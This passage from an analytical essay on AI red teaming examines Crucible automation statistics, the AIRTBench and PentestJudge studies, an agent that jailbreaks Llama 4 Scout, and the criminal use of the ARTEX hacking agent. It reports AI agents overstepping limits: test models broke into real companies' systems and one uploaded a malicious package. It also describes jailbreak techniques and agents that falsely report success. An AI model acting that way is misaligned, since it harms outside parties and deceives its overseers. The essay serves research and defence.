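| By hand only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Automation only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The 69.5% combines the last two rows, in which 241 of 347 pairs were solved. Those 347 pairs are 5.2% of all pairs, so the paper's 5.2% is a share of pairs, although Mulla and colleagues describe it once as a share of users and once as a share of attacks. Automation's share of attacks was probably much larger, since one user made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, presumably using automation.

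Counting mixed approaches as automated lowered the headline figure, but it also makes the figure harder to interpret, because a user whose script failed and who then solved the challenge by hand counts as a success for automation. The mixed group also lacks quick manual solves, since anyone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so the table can't show whether combining the two methods helps. Mulla and colleagues suggest that combining them may be the best approach, but in their data it did worse than automation alone.

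The way they identified automation is a bigger problem. They started with rules that classed sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of requests, and had two language models judge the less obvious cases. One model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. Under these rules, someone who gives up after five messages counts as a manual failure, while someone who sends more than 1,000 requests counts as automated and has had far more chances to succeed.

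Some of that is a real benefit of automation, since a script can keep trying after most people would give up. In one challenge, a chatbot guarded a hidden table in a cinema's database. An automated session failed 613 times before a misspelled table name got through, and the chatbot printed the contents while saying that the request was not permitted. But users also chose their own method, and those who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) raises a similar concern about open contests, where many inexperienced entrants can make human attackers look worse than they are.

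The mix of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues worried that users automated the harder challenges more often, but that would, if anything, lower the automated solve rate. Reweighting the manual results to match the challenges on which people used automation still gives a manual solve rate of about 48%. Automation also had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a handful of people had used it.

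So automation probably helps, but the study can't show that it adds 21.8 percentage points. To measure that, Dreadnode would have to randomly assign comparable users to work by hand or with scripts for the same amount of time. Later evidence also suggests that automation helps. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. When its developers replaced human red-teamers' attacks in test scenarios with the model's own, the model succeeded substantially more often on average. The developers cautioned that this doesn't make it better than people at everything.

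### Testing a language model product

The NVIDIA findings suggest that a company with a language model product should start by testing the software around the model. Testers can check whether the application runs model-written code, fetches documents that the user shouldn't see, or loads images from addresses the model supplies. They can do this without measuring how easily the model is fooled, and fixing any problems they find limits the damage when somebody fools the model.

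The per-attempt success rate of an attack on a model means little without the number of attempts an attacker gets. At 2% per attempt, someone who can try 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. This is a good reason to limit how fast users can send requests, as Mulla and colleagues recommend. Rare successes are also easy to miss. At brig1's success rate of 0.03%, 1,000 attempts would all fail about three times in four. Yet 14 people solved brig1, which gave them the ability to run commands.

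Scripts can make that many attempts, but they don't replace people. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss the unnatural strings of text that algorithms find, while automated methods tend not to discover tricks that people came up with, such as rephrasing a forbidden request in the past tense. Once somebody has found such a trick, a script can try hundreds of variations.

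Automation is harder in most products than in Crucible, where a flag proves that an attack succeeded. A company that tests for bad medical advice has to decide what counts as bad, then check thousands of replies. A single bad reply may be a fluke. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest required entrants to show that an input was statistically likely to produce bad output. Companies need to run their own tests instead of relying on Crucible's solve rates, since most of its challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which were already dated when the study came out.

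## AI agents as attackers and red teamers, 2025–2026

An agent has more freedom than the scripts in Dreadnode's automation study, which did what they were written to do. It is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to try next. The code, tools and instructions that let the model do this are called its harness.

Pearce sees hacking with AI as a natural extension of red teaming. He discussed it in Craig's *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, an undated episode of the podcast Found in the Rockies, where he used a variant of his old slogan, "offense leads defense". According to the episode notes, he thinks more eyes on a system, even artificial ones, find more flaws, and that this speeds up both innovation and exposure. Brad Palm, a Dreadnode colleague who appeared with him, compared the change to the leap from muskets to machine guns.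 Both a system's owner and an intruder can use agents to look for flaws, but the intruder needs only one that the owner hasn't fixed.

Pearce's position on regulation is vaguer. According to the same notes, he thinks that regulation and rules of engagement must evolve to keep pace with AI systems that private companies develop. That view doesn't settle whether the duties should fall on the company that trains a model, whoever publishes a hacking tool or the person who runs it. He also discussed regulation and the ethics of attacking models in CyberScoop's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security*, another undated podcast.

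### Solving a challenge once

In June 2025, four of Pearce's colleagues at Dreadnode published *AIRTBench*, which tested twelve language models on 70 of Crucible's hacking challenges. Pearce was not an author. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player, could write and run Python, and had up to 100 steps to submit the flag. The researchers normally ran each model ten times on each challenge.

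Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. It solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once, or 61%, but succeeded in only 328 of its 700 runs, or 46.9%. The 61% treats a challenge as solved whether the model succeeded once in ten runs or every time. Dividing a model's successes by its runs on the challenges it solved at least once shows how reliable it was:

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Success rate on those challenges |
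|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 | 328 of 700 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 | 240 of 700 | 62% |
| o3-mini | 33 of 70 | 199 of 700 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 of 70 | 7 of 700 | 10% |

Meta's Llama 4 Scout solved seven challenges once each. One success may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times, but a company that wants a routine test to find the same flaw every month should look at the share of successful runs.

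Claude succeeded in 62% of runs on prompt injection, 32% on model inversion and 26% on system exploitation. It solved the only extraction challenge in every run, but failed every run on audio evasion and on getting chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. The researchers gave averages "across all models" of 49% for prompt injection, 11% for inversion and 7% for system exploitation. Those averages match the results of the six strongest models, so the figures for all twelve would be lower.

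The scores date from mid-2025, and the harness held some models back even then. Agents had to put their code between a particular pair of tags, and Alibaba's Qwen model made a syntax error in 697 of its 700 runs, so its total of two solved challenges probably reflects formatting at least as much as hacking skill. Agents also guessed a lot, submitting 73,182 wrong flags in total. Wrong guesses would matter more in a real break-in, where there is no flag check to catch an agent that wrongly reports success.

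### Minutes against months

*AIRTBench* claims that agents were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On one called turtle, human solvers took an average of 1,296.5 hours, about 8,700 times as long as Claude's 8.9 minutes.

The human times can't be time spent working. The average for brig1, where users had to trick an agent into running system commands, was 2,439.9 hours. This is more than 101 days around the clock, so it presumably includes nights, day jobs and weeks when the person had given up. Even bear4, which 82% of the people who tried it solved, averaged 41.6 hours. The agents' times cover only the runs in which they succeeded, and Claude solved turtle in one run out of ten. Agents were surely faster on many challenges, but these figures can't show by how much.

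Almost all the challenges were public, and the agents' computers had internet access. A published solution could have been in a model's training data, or the model could have looked one up during the test. The three models that solved turtle did so in quite different ways, and no model solved brig1, which is some evidence against widespread copying. But models may still have used published solutions on the easier challenges. A fairer comparison would use unpublished challenges, block web searches and count only the hours people spent working.

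### What a flag leaves out

A flag proves that an agent got in, but not that it avoided crashing a server on the way or attacking a machine that the client had put off limits. A human tester who did either could lose the contract, or worse, even after reaching the goal.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it was investigating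 its own models. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). A test that checks only whether an agent completed its task would not detect this behaviour.

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to grade an agent's conduct as well as its results. Pearce is the last of the five authors, all from Dreadnode. A second language model reads the record of everything the agent did and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The questions come from a tree that human experts help write. A broad requirement, such as respecting the limits of the test, is divided into narrower ones until each is specific enough to answer, such as whether the agent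 left a particular machine alone.

The questions cover three areas:

- **Goals:** whether the agent got the access it was after.
- **Conduct:** how carefully it worked, for example whether it checked for security software before acting. Caldwell and colleagues call this operational security.
- **Craft:** whether it tried several methods before giving up, and kept looking for further flaws after finding one.

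Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and each branch gets the weighted average of the answers below it. If goals have a weight of 3 and the other two areas a weight of 1 each, an agent with 1.0 for goals, 0.5 for conduct and 0.8 for craft gets (3 + 0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 5, or 0.86. The agent might have attacked a forbidden machine and still received this high score, because an average lets success make up for a violation. A company should therefore probably treat some questions as vetoes.

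To test the judge, the team had an agent running on GPT-4.1 try to take over part of a practice office network of five Windows machines. They compared the judge's answers on three of the agent's records with human experts' answers. The best-scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random answers. It cost about $9 per record, compared with roughly $94 for a person.

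Claude's overall F1 was 0.83, but most of the questions were about goals, where it scored 0.86. On conduct, the main reason to have such a judge, it scored only 0.50, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 despite a lower overall F1 of 0.79. The reported margin of error, ±0.05, comes from grading the same three records five times each, so it measures how consistent the judge was, not how well it would do on a different network.

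Some of the judges' mistakes show why conduct is harder to grade. One account on the practice network was off limits, and in some runs the agent attacked it anyway. Weaker judges looked at a few of the agent's actions, found no mention of the account and passed the agent. One successful login confirms that an agent got in, but a judge has to search the whole record, which averaged 138 actions, to confirm that the agent never touched an account. Other judges misunderstood the experts' ban on guessing passwords against live accounts and failed the agent for cracking stolen password data offline, which was allowed. More precise wording fixed such errors.

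Even an accurate judge that reads the record afterwards can only report a break-in. To prevent one, a company would have to check each action before it runs or disconnect the test from the internet.

### An agent that runs the red team

Pearce's most direct statement on red teaming agents is *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026). All three work at Dreadnode, and using the paper's agent requires access to the company's platform. They argue that testers now spend more time assembling attacks than probing targets. They cite Pearce's own Counterfit as one example of a tool that is too complicated for non-experts.

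With the new agent, the tester describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent does the rest:

1. It chooses an attack from a catalogue of more than 45, along with any changes to the wording, such as translation or role-play, and writes a Python script.
2. It runs the script. A model proposes a prompt, the target replies, another model scores the reply from 0 to 1, and the loop repeats with an improved prompt.
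3. It collects the results and summarises them.
4. It files a report that rates each finding's severity and matches it to industry standards.

The tester can then ask for a different attack without explaining everything again. Dheekonda and colleagues say that people still decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable.

For their case study, they used the agent to attack Llama 4 Scout, the model that had seven successful runs in *AIRTBench*. They gave the agent 68 goals, such as getting the model to write malware or biased job advertisements. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and they reported an attack success rate of 85%.

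Their own labels don't support the 85% figure. They classed 401 attacks as jailbreaks, in which the model fully complied, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The success rate is therefore 59.5%, or 62.5% including partial successes. The 85% matches the 573 "findings", which include every attack that scored at least 0.3. Of these, 421 scored 0.5 or more, exactly the number of full and partial successes. The other 152 were therefore almost certainly refusals that the judge scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

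Another problem is that Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three types of attack they used, which can't average to 85%. They may have counted a goal as achieved if any attempt at it worked, much as *AIRTBench* does for its 61%.

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Across 7,727 trials, the attacks refined prompts to raise the judge's score, so any reply that the judge tended to overrate was likely to be counted as a success. Kimi K2 had done fairly well as a judge in PentestJudge, with an F1 of 0.79, but on a different task. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets people correct the labels. The case study gives no error rate from a human check. It also doesn't report how often Llama 4 Scout would have complied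 with a single plain request, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks added.

Llama 4 Scout still does not look safe. Even 59.5% is high, and some of the replies that Dheekonda and colleagues describe were plainly dangerous.

There is less evidence for the claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. Dheekonda and colleagues measured the three hours, but nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. They also say that the case study was quick because it used a limited set of attacks and goals, and that a comprehensive assessment takes days, based on their internal work. They haven't tested whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. By 2026 a tester could also ask an ordinary coding agent to write scripts for a free tool such as PyRIT, and comparing the agent with that approach would be more useful than comparing it with writing everything by hand. The agent probably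 does save a lot of tedious work, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

### ARTEX

In 2021 Pearce had seen little sign that criminals were attacking AI models, but by 2026 criminals and spies were using models to attack other systems. In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free tool for testing network security. Its user sets a goal in plain language, and several agents look for flaws, exploit them and move on to the next step. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, most often cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

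According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some intrusions, they went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another, against customers of a cloud backup service, gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 organisations. Poireault's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the second campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state.

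This largely supports Pearce's point about artificial eyes. The FBI found ARTEX especially good at detecting flaws in systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. An agent will check hundreds of these systems, which a person may not bother to do.

The scale is harder to judge. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live installations open to the internet. Another security firm, Censys, found 1,465, but Poireault notes that about 650 of them sat in two blocks of identically configured servers, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Both firms counted installations rather than attacks, and some installations may belong to legitimate testers, but neither count includes installations behind firewalls.

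Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports research by the security firm CrowdStrike on a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries but installed its backdoor at about nine of them. Check Point found that ARTEX's agents could run large attacks for a few hundred dollars with little human input, but that they still failed and hallucinated successes. Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, though the FBI's alert and the companies' reports broadly agree.

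### The groups that stayed away

Ransomware gangs encrypt victims' files and demand payment to unlock them. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, the threat analyst BushidoToken (2026) found smaller and newer gangs experimenting with AI agents, but little public evidence that the most successful groups, such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida, had adopted them.

BushidoToken's explanation is mostly about business. Top gangs often buy access to company networks from specialists, so they have less use for a tool that is best at breaking in. Their own work starts once they are inside, where a noisy or erratic agent could alert the defenders and cost the gang a seven-figure payment. Commercial AI services may also keep logs that help the police, and running a capable model privately takes expensive hardware.

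The argument about noise is the most convincing. The FBI also describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and reports that security software blocked some of its attempts to move through networks. The argument about cost is weaker. BushidoToken cites an affiliate of two established gangs who spent $23,900 on AI models, a small sum next to a seven-figure ransom. Another affiliate reportedly used an agent tool inside victims' networks, where agents are supposed to be of little value. Absence from public incident reports is also limited evidence, since BushidoToken thinks top gangs probably use private models for tasks that leave little trace, such as writing code.

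### Whether to publish

ARTEX is a difficult case for Pearce's argument that offense drives defense. Attackers were using the tool within about a month of its release, and the FBI issued its alert in November. Defenders may well have improved their systems since then, but the attackers had a head start of about three months.

Withdrawing the tool did little to prevent misuse. Its developer, who said it was only for authorised testing, took it down on 8 October, but the campaign against more than 200 organisations began on 17 October. Copies and a commercial version were still spreading in November. Anyone who publishes a tool like this should therefore assume that they can't take it back.

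Attackers would still have had agents if ARTEX had stayed private. Censys found a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, on 70 of the servers running ARTEX. This supports Pearce's view that somebody else will build such tools anyway, but new releases can still do harm. According to the FBI, ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. If BushidoToken is right that the best criminals gained little from it, much of the added danger came from people who couldn't have done the work themselves. Inexperienced defenders also gain from free tools, but they still have to fix what the tools find.

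The case for publishing is stronger for tools that help defenders without carrying out the whole attack. A benchmark such as *AIRTBench* mainly measures what agents can do. The case for PentestJudge is less clear because its questions about conduct include both whether an agent respected its client's limits and whether it avoided actions that security software would notice. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using the judge's answers as rewards to train better agents. Training on the client's limits would make agents safer to hire, but training on stealth could fix the weakness that seems to deter the top ransomware gangs. A developer could publish the questions about limits and keep the ones about stealth private.
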